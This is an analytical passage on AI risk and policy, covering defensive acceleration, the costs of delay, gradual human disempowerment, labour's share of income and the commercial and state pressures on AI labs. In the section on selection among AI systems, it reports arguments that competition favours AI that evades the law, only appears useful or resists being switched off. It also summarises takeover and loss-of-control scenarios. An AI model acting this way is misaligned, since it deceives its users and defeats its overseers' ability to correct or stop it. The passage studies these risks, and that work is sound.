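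In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that defensive technology might not be ready soon enough, and discussed legal liability and a temporary limit on computing power as ways to gain time. Later that year he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objected that the AI becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences stay much the same. In his view, if AI can invent a plague in a few years, people can use AI in those years to improve vaccines, air filters and disease monitoring.

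The obvious difficulty with d/acc is that attackers and defenders often use the same tools. A program that finds security holes helps a company repair them and a criminal exploit them. A biologist designing a vaccine may need to know which mutations would make a virus spread faster. Even missile defense can help an attacker, since a country that can shoot down every missile has less to fear if it starts a war.

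The difficulty is smaller than it looks for some of these tools, because a defender can sometimes use them first. If a company searches its program for holes before releasing it, criminals who later run the same search will find fewer. Whether the tool helps defence then depends on who has it and when. This puts Buterin's two tests in conflict, because giving the company a head start means keeping the tool from other people for a while, and publishing it for everyone gives it to criminals too.

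The tests also work better for an air filter than for a frontier AI model. A general model can help with vaccines, burglary and homework, so there is no single direction to encourage. A government could still fund its defensive uses and restrict some other uses. But d/acc doesn't settle how fast companies should make general models more capable, which is what accelerationists and their critics mostly disagree about.

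### What a defender of speed has to show

Someone who wants AI sooner can accept every number in the break-even calculation and still win the argument by showing that delay adds little safety or that the danger doesn't depend on how fast AI is developed.

The first is easiest for someone who thinks the danger is small. If the risk of extinction is 2 per cent, a year of safety research would have to remove more than 37 per cent of that risk to justify a year's delay by the 0.74-point standard. If the risk is 20 per cent, removing about 4 per cent of it is enough, so a defender of speed who accepts that figure has to argue that a year of safety research would achieve almost nothing.

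Nobody has measured how much the researchers would achieve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who wants to limit the danger in each month and delay development by no more than a year. As in his model of competing labs, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, here a permanent loss of control over AI. To meet the monthly limit, researchers must halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes about three months if they use all of a lab's computing power. They can do this in time only if their work is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

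If research is a little more productive than that, a lab that concentrates on safety first and then resumes development can cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Even if only one in ten such catastrophes killed everyone, this would lower the risk of extinction by 6.7 percentage points, nine times the break-even figure, for a delay of at most a year. But Gan took the 75 per cent from forecasters' judgements and set the productivity of research to fit other judgements by the same forecasters, so a defender of speed can reasonably reject both.

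The other way to defend speed is to show that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on when it happens. This would be believable if labs took the same precautions at any pace, but in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams get ahead by skipping precautions. A defender of speed would need evidence that real labs keep their tests and safeguards when a rival is close, or that these precautions make little difference.

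The case for faster development is stronger when a delay would be wasted. In Gan's model, a pause stops the risk from training a stronger AI, but the risk from using the current one continues every month. If a lab spends the pause serving customers instead of doing safety research, it is no better prepared when development resumes, and the public has lived with the existing risk for longer.

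## Markets that no longer need workers, 2023–2026

The calculations about delay assume that a catastrophe happens on a particular day. Some researchers think people could instead lose control of their future over many years, even if no AI system rebels. Critch's production web, the network of automated companies that gradually uses up what people need, was an early version of this idea. Later versions give more detail on why companies and governments look after people now, and why they might stop.

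### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will evolve much as living things do. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes, so products such as web browsers can meet them. Browsers differed, each version built on the last, and users left Internet Explorer for Chrome. Microsoft later built a new browser on the same technology as Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, because companies make many of them, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells.

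The conditions show only that selection will happen. Hendrycks uses competition between firms to explain what it will favour. In his account, a company that starts using AI has its staff check the results. When the staff have found nothing to correct for months, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. Later it gives the AI broader goals, then access to its bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do this lose business to firms that do.

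Dropping the checks can be sensible for the firm but bad for everyone else, because much of the benefit of the checks may go to people outside the firm.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour "selfish" systems, those whose behaviour helps them spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend it. An AI told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. A system that only looks useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and a system that is awkward to switch off will tend to stay on.

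So far, though, people decide which AI systems spread, which is more like breeding than natural selection. Farmers who bred dogs to guard sheep probably didn't breed the ones that bit their children. Customers likewise favour AI systems that do what they want, and the law can change which firms win, as in the earlier example of careless and careful firms. Hendrycks's best answer is that people can select only for what they can see. A customer who can't tell a true answer from a convincing one will reward both. His argument is therefore strongest for work that buyers can't check, and it would be stronger still if AI systems designed their own successors with little supervision.

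### What ties institutions to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require selfish AI. In one of its examples, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee mostly for their own benefit, because she has money to pay them. She gets that money mainly by working. If AI does her job more cheaply, suppliers have less reason to provide her with coffee or anything else.

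Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people even where nobody votes. AI could remove this dependence, and that would weaken deliberate control too, since a strike achieves little against a company that doesn't need the strikers.

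| Institution | What it needs from people now | What people could lose if AI supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and customers with wages to spend | Bargaining power and a say in what companies produce |
| State | Taxes, officials, police and soldiers | Influence as taxpayers, and the chance to refuse unjust orders |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | A limit on how harmful an idea can become and still survive |

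Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and autonomous weapons might remove that check. In culture, an idea that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

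Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could intervene when the economy stops serving people, but that influence between institutions can also make things worse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes, and automated companies could do the same. Even a good policy may replace the economic problem with a political one. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

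People might be disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In the relative version, they are richer than now but have a shrinking share of control over what happens. In the absolute version, they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. For example, a field might earn £300 a year from wheat and £3,000 from solar panels that power a data centre. Its owner will switch to solar unless people can pay more for bread or the law forbids the switch.

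The relative version is much easier to believe, because it requires only that AI activity grow faster than everything else. The absolute version also requires that people lose the political power to protect their food supply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair, since millions of people who have lost their jobs might well vote for a government that restricts AI. Much depends on the order in which AI replaces jobs. If it replaces accountants ten years before it replaces soldiers and police, then for ten years people will have a strong reason to object while governments still need their cooperation.

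### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state lives largely on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its citizens, so it depends less on their work than other states do. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, point out that such a state gains little from building schools, because educated citizens don't bring in more oil money. They expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to have the same incentive, but stronger. Oil runs out and needs some workers to extract it, whereas AI keeps improving and might eventually need none.

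Oil states vary widely in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The research that Drago and Laine cite for this comparison attributes such differences to rulers' fear of losing power, which leads some of them to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine expect this motive to weaken if AI surveillance and drones make revolts easy to stop.

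Norway did better than either. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its national fund now holds over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil may damage democracy only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly from natural resources and stayed democratic.

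This is encouraging for countries that are democracies when advanced AI arrives, but none of these cases is a full test, because no government has yet been able to do without its people altogether. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its public revenue from oil, so it still needs Norwegians to pay most of the rest and to staff its army and police. Oil states do show that a government can neglect people it needs less.

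### How easily machines replace people

How much income workers lose depends on how well machines can replace them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that capital and labour have so far depended on each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when hammers are plentiful, an extra one earns its owner little and workers earn more. This has kept the owners of hammers from taking an ever larger share of income. That limit disappears if robots can use the hammers.

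Economists often represent this with the following production function:

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between machines and people. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines. σ is 0.5 if firms respond by using about 5 per cent more machines per worker, and 2 if they use about 20 per cent more. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

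If competition means that capital and labour each earn what an extra unit adds to output, then

capital's share ÷ labour's share = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

Suppose capital starts with 30 per cent of income and labour with 70, a ratio of about 0.43, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If σ = 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio rises tenfold to 4.3 and labour's share falls to 19 per cent. If σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.0043 and labour's share rises to 99.6 per cent.

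| σ | Capital's share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.4 times the old level | 2.0 times the old level |
| 1 | 30% | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 81% | 13.7 times | 3.7 times |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 30.7 times | Unchanged |

Trammell and Patel think AI will move the economy from the top of this table towards the bottom. The last column shows that this needn't make workers poorer. With σ = 2, workers experience relative disempowerment, ending up with 19 per cent of income even though their wages almost quadruple.

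Wages can fall if AI and people compete for something scarce. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI and workers use the same buildings and equipment. As AI expands, labour's share of income falls if σ, which measures how easily AI can substitute for workers, is above 1, but wages fall only if σ is above about 3. At that level, AI is so similar to a person that adding more of it has much the same effect as adding many new workers who must share the existing equipment.

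But capital may never rise a hundredfold. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that people stop investing when returns get too low. If capital is worth three years' output at the start, a hundredfold increase in the σ = 2 example cuts its return from 10 per cent a year to 3.7 per cent. Albrecht thinks savers want about 3 to 5 per cent after depreciation. If machines lost even 5 per cent of their value a year, investment would stop long before capital had grown that much. AI hardware may lose value much faster because newer models keep replacing it. A chip that loses 30 per cent of its value in a year has to earn at least 33 per cent to be worth buying. Albrecht thinks capital's share could rise to 50, 60 or even 70 per cent and then stop.

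Trammell and Patel could answer that AI will keep making machines more productive, and that robots that build robots will make machines cheaper. Either would keep returns up for longer, but a high σ alone doesn't reduce labour's share to zero.

### What the figures of 2026 show

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. Albrecht describes most estimates of σ as well below 1. But these studies cover the period before ChatGPT, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that such estimates concern traditional capital, not AI. A lathe can't do the job of the person who operates it, so economists can't infer much from its σ about a program that can do an accountant's job. O'Neill and colleagues report that many economists expect AI to create new jobs as earlier machines did, while many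 AI researchers expect it to replace people in most mental work.

Labour's share of income in the United States has been falling. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An earlier estimate for that quarter, in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), was 1.6 per cent, or just under one percentage point, lower than a year before. On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income that quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

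The US labour share of national income began falling long before modern AI. Barr, a Federal Reserve official quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. GDN Online attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation, and Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly since the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reports that corporate profit margins keep breaking records.

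A falling labour share doesn't establish the value of σ either, because the formula assumes that competition sets wages and profits. If employers gain bargaining power, labour's share falls with no change in what machines can do. A better test would be whether the share falls fastest in the industries that use AI most, after allowing for other changes in those industries. For now, the American figures are compatible with Trammell and Patel's forecast but only weak evidence for it.

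### Who would own the machines

If most income comes from capital, who owns the capital matters much more. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of investments and all income came from capital, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

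They expect the real result to be more unequal than that, because people own different kinds of capital. Poorer Americans who have any wealth often have much of it in a house, which can't be used to make chips or robots. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares, and ordinary investors can't easily buy into private AI start-ups.

The gap could then keep growing, since rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 20 per cent a year and the other by 15, the first will be more than eight times as large after 50 years. At present the poorer family's children might catch up by earning high wages, but full automation would end that chance. Trammell and Patel think full automation would also make it harder for poor countries to catch up, because those countries have grown mainly by giving underused workers better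 equipment.

### Ways for people to keep their share

The most direct remedy is for everyone to own some of the capital. A government could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to its citizens, much as Norway invests its oil money for the whole country. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people wealthy, but they worry that AI systems would still make most of the decisions. But owners who receive the profits can choose what to spend them on, and companies would have a reason to supply it. An economy would serve nobody only if AI systems owned property or the owners stopped monitoring what their companies do. It seems more likely that a few people would own nearly everything, and that the economy would serve them very well and neglect everyone else.

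Governments could also tax capital. In the example with σ = 2, a 20 per cent tax on income from capital would give each worker a payment about three times their original wage, if it didn't discourage investment. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. But investors can move capital abroad, which would make redistribution harder. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much as the other in about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes a year at most. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a tax that rises with wealth. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances, because this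 would probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

Albrecht objects that taxing capital while companies still need workers would lower wages, because less investment means less equipment for each worker. This is a good reason not to tax investment heavily now. But if voters wait until workers hardly matter to the economy, they'll have to pass the tax when the owners of capital are at their most powerful. A government could instead pass a law now that raises the tax only if labour's share of income falls below a certain level, though a later government could repeal it.

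All of this depends on people keeping their political power. People who don't work can still get a good deal from a democracy if they vote, as pensioners do. Trammell and Patel add that power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being useful, and AI may give more people that ability. They hope people can find a form of it strong enough to give everyone a say but too weak to bring down civilisation. It is hard to see what this would be, and a society in which anyone could release a plague would probably accept extensive surveillance to prevent it.

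The example of pensioners also has a limit, because the officials who count their votes and the police who protect them are still human. A government with an automated army could ignore an election where one with a human army might not dare to. People who want elections to remain binding should therefore perhaps worry less about keeping jobs in general than about who staffs the army, the police and the courts.

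Some work may also stay human because customers prefer it that way. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people found new kinds of work to value after machines took over most farm labour, and he expects this to happen again. Someone who could listen to a perfect recording for free may still pay to hear a string quartet live. If machines make everything else cheap and people spend more on human work like this, labour's share of income could even rise. Trammell and Patel accept this possibility as long as some important goods still require human workers.

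Drago and Laine reply that most parents would want a human to teach their children, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for one. This assumes that voters can't make the government pay. Private demand is also limited, because people who have lost their wages can't hire one another for long without some other income. If a few thousand families own the capital, most people who still have jobs will work for them.

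## What drives the laboratories: money, belief and states, 2015–2026

Money may not be why the labs are building advanced AI, even if its owners end up with most of the world's income. There are four common explanations for the race. Competing labs may hurry because a slow lab loses customers and investors. Founders may believe that powerful AI will transform the world, and want to build it whether or not it is profitable. Governments may be pushing their companies to get ahead of rival states. And some people may build AI despite its dangers because they fear that someone worse will otherwise build it first.

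| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial competition | Labs spend where customers or investors will pay, and drop safeguards that lose business | Labs start long before there is a market, or turn down profitable work |
| Belief in powerful AI | Founders accept years of losses, and keep training new models when selling the old ones would pay better | Founders settle for a profitable product |
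| Rivalry between states | Governments fund and direct labs, and keep chips from rivals | Governments obstruct their own best labs, or let rivals buy chips |
| Fear of a worse winner | Labs slow down when they have a safe lead, or when they trust the leader | Labs race just as hard against people they trust |

If the founders' beliefs drive the race, different founders would have produced a different race, which contradicts the claim that competition drives it regardless of what anyone wants. The fear that someone worse will win fits that claim more easily, because people who would all prefer to wait can frighten one another into hurrying.

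### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

In May 2015 Sam Altman suggested in an email to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a charity. It had nothing to sell, and its founders said that having no shareholders to pay would leave it free to work for everyone's benefit. The belief that AI was coming and the fear that someone worse would build it first explain OpenAI's founding much better than commercial competition does.

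In response to this fear, OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI has not stopped competing with anyone under this commitment, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

Training larger models soon took more money than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the charity, that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The founders may have kept their aims, but they could now pursue them only while investors expected a return.

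On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, and no investor could outvote it. But it couldn't make anyone work for the company, which would have been worth very little without its researchers and Microsoft's computers. Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Many may also have trusted him more than directors who barely explained themselves. The board never told employees that a particular model was dangerous,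 so we don't know whether employees would have revolted against a pause for safety.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the charity's control of the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have blocked the plan, and after talks with them OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the charity in control. Since the restructuring in October 2025, the charity has held about 26 per cent of the company and appointed its board. Microsoft has held about 27 per cent, and investors' returns are no longer capped.

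The charity lost the contest of 2023, when it had only its own authority, but kept formal control when public officials could insist on it. The arrangement may not last. A critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Investors now expect that sale in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

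### Anthropic's founders, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no charity above it. Anthropic says its founders thought this legal form wasn't enough, because it allows directors to balance the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answer to the public or give them a reason to put the public interest first. So the company created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

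According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, the Trust will generally elect a majority of the board after the sale. On most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, the seven founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, however few shares they own. The company's business partners will mostly hold non-voting shares. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' extra votes are partly meant to insulate them from outside shareholders.

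The Trust is weaker than its right to elect a majority suggests. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that six weeks before the sale, the Trust controlled four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty. Its three directors couldn't outvote the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's chief executive and staff could together defeat the board by voting, whereas OpenAI's did so in 2023 by threatening to leave.

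Outside shareholders can't make Anthropic hurry by replacing its leaders, but they can refuse to pay much for its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might do this because of the company's duty to the public. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases or limit its sales. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay employees in shares, so competition can put pressure on a lab even when nobody can dismiss its founders.

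### Growth that the labs have already promised to pay for

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million after a second-quarter profit of $974 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power rented at short notice and at high prices. It would still have made a profit without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' gifts to charity.

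Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) puts the company's value at the start of trading at $1.5 trillion.

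The whole industry is growing quickly. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93 per cent from data centres, according to Xinhua. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

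Labs sign contracts for computing power years in advance, because data centres take years to build and a rival may take the space. Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year and agrees to pay $100 billion a year for computing power, starting in two years. Its revenue must grow by 29 per cent a year to cover that bill alone. If revenue grows by 10 per cent a year, the lab will earn about $73 billion by then and be $27 billion short. The lab could have stayed at its present size before it signed, but now it must grow or persuade investors that it soon will.

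Anthropic has disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Of that total, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments.

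Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity however little they use. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". This is much like the external pressure Marx described, except that part of it comes from the company's own contracts.

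The pressure isn't immediate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. Together, these sums would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over. Anthropic can therefore absorb a delay of a few weeks, as it did when it chose to postpone training its next model, but it will need far more revenue to pay the later bills.

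Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also tied themselves to its growth. Google, which rents computing power to Anthropic, bought about $10 billion of its stock in November. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and has offered to lend Anthropic money to help buy it, bought about $1 billion. If Anthropic slowed down for long, Broadcom could lose as a seller, a lender and an owner. The $17 billion came from customers, so the demand isn't imaginary, but these ties give more companies a reason to want the growth to continue.

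### Whether the losses are a sign of belief

OpenAI lost money for years, but losses are evidence of belief rather than a search for profit only if the chance of profit was too small to justify them. Amazon also lost money for years, and its investors expected profit later. OpenAI's chance of profit probably was too small in 2015, when it had no plan for making money, but that is much less true of a lab whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year.

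El Louadi explained the spending as a bubble. In November 2025 he borrowed the economist David McWilliams's phrase "digital lettuce" for AI chips, because they lose value quickly, and said that revenue lagged behind spending. Revenue has grown since then, which answers part of his argument, but a lab that has to replace its chips every few years still needs customers who will keep paying for the replacements.

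Anthropic's accounts also make its losses look larger than they are. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge on financing agreements. The charge arose largely because the company had become more valuable, which raised the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year was a positive $3.9 billion.

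In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Owners who wanted only quick profits could have cut the research and kept most of that $9.7 billion.

They couldn't have done so for long if rivals kept improving. Price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI do the research that produces better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. So a founder who believes in powerful AI and one who cares only about market share would both spend the $9.7 billion.

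A laboratory's beliefs are easier to see when acting on them costs it money. Anthropic refused to give the US military permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, because these could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely took Anthropic's side in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company has warned investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or buy nothing. The refusal wasn't purely a sacrifice, since it may have pleased employees and some customers, but a company motivated only by money would probably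 have agreed to the military's terms.

Nolan also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Greed is a poor explanation of why someone with that view would build AI, since he would die too. He may think the benefits are worth the risk, or that others would build it anyway and take less care.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

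The labs' safety rules show how they expect to behave when a rival is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists the safeguards the company requires before it releases dangerous models. If another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to check first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other lab. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an adjustment.

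Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with a stricter rule, which PC Gamer quotes as a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic allowed an exception for an emergency, such as a reckless rogue state close to causing a catastrophe. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

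Anthropic tightened its safeguards under the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, mainly against people who might use it to make biological or chemical weapons. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer had to protect them against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said these insiders weren't important to the dangers in question. That may be right, and the company didn't mention rivals, but the policy didn't bind Anthropic very tightly if it could change the rules a week before a release.

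In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reports that an executive said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues more fully that if one careful developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and its promises to delay now depend on what its rivals do.

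| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
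| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or that AI has dramatically sped up AI progress. Separately, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not commit to delaying.

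The last row of the table describes the most dangerous case, which the promises don't cover. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. But promises that depend on what rivals do can be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain a slowdown because each will slow down only if the other does. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

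Anthropic also wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while the others carry on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". So it gave up its promise because of what competitors might do. This is good evidence that competition weakens safety rules even before the feared situation arises. It isn't evidence of whether the motive is profit or fear of a worse developer winning, because either could lead to the same change. The promise to delay while far ahead would be a test of which it is, since a company that cared only about profit would use a large lead to sell more, but no lab has yet had to keep such a promise.

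### The race with China

Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building powerful AI before authoritarian states such as China do. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of this view reason that AI matching the best people at every mental task will soon be feasible, and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. Supporters also argue that a hostile state with that lead would be a lasting threat, and that such a state is already racing to build this AI or soon will be. They add that slowing down would delay safety research too, because researchers need advanced models to study.

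On this view, winning means more than having the best models for a year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no GDP race, because growth has no finish line. If AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, the country that comes second can catch up, so losing is much less frightening.

If AI does give such an advantage, racing becomes more dangerous, because a country that expects to lose its independence when its rival finishes has a reason to attack first. The two philosophers also argue that racing makes sense if the other side is certain to race, but that each side can influence what the other does. A government that announces a race makes one more likely. They didn't think a race to general AI was under way when they wrote in 2025, although American officials were already talking as if it were. A commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a programme modelled on the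 Manhattan Project, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

The evidence about China's aims is mixed. In 2017 its government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI, and contains little about building a superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Published plans may also leave out military aims. China seems to want to be strong in AI, but it is much less certain that its leaders expect one winner to dominate everyone else.

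American policy is also inconsistent with an all-out race. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, as the theory of state rivalry predicts. Yet in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were more powerful than any it could sell there before, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. One argument for such sales is that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a government that thought world domination was at stake would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips needed to achieve it, or to try to drive customers away from Anthropic, one of its own best labs.

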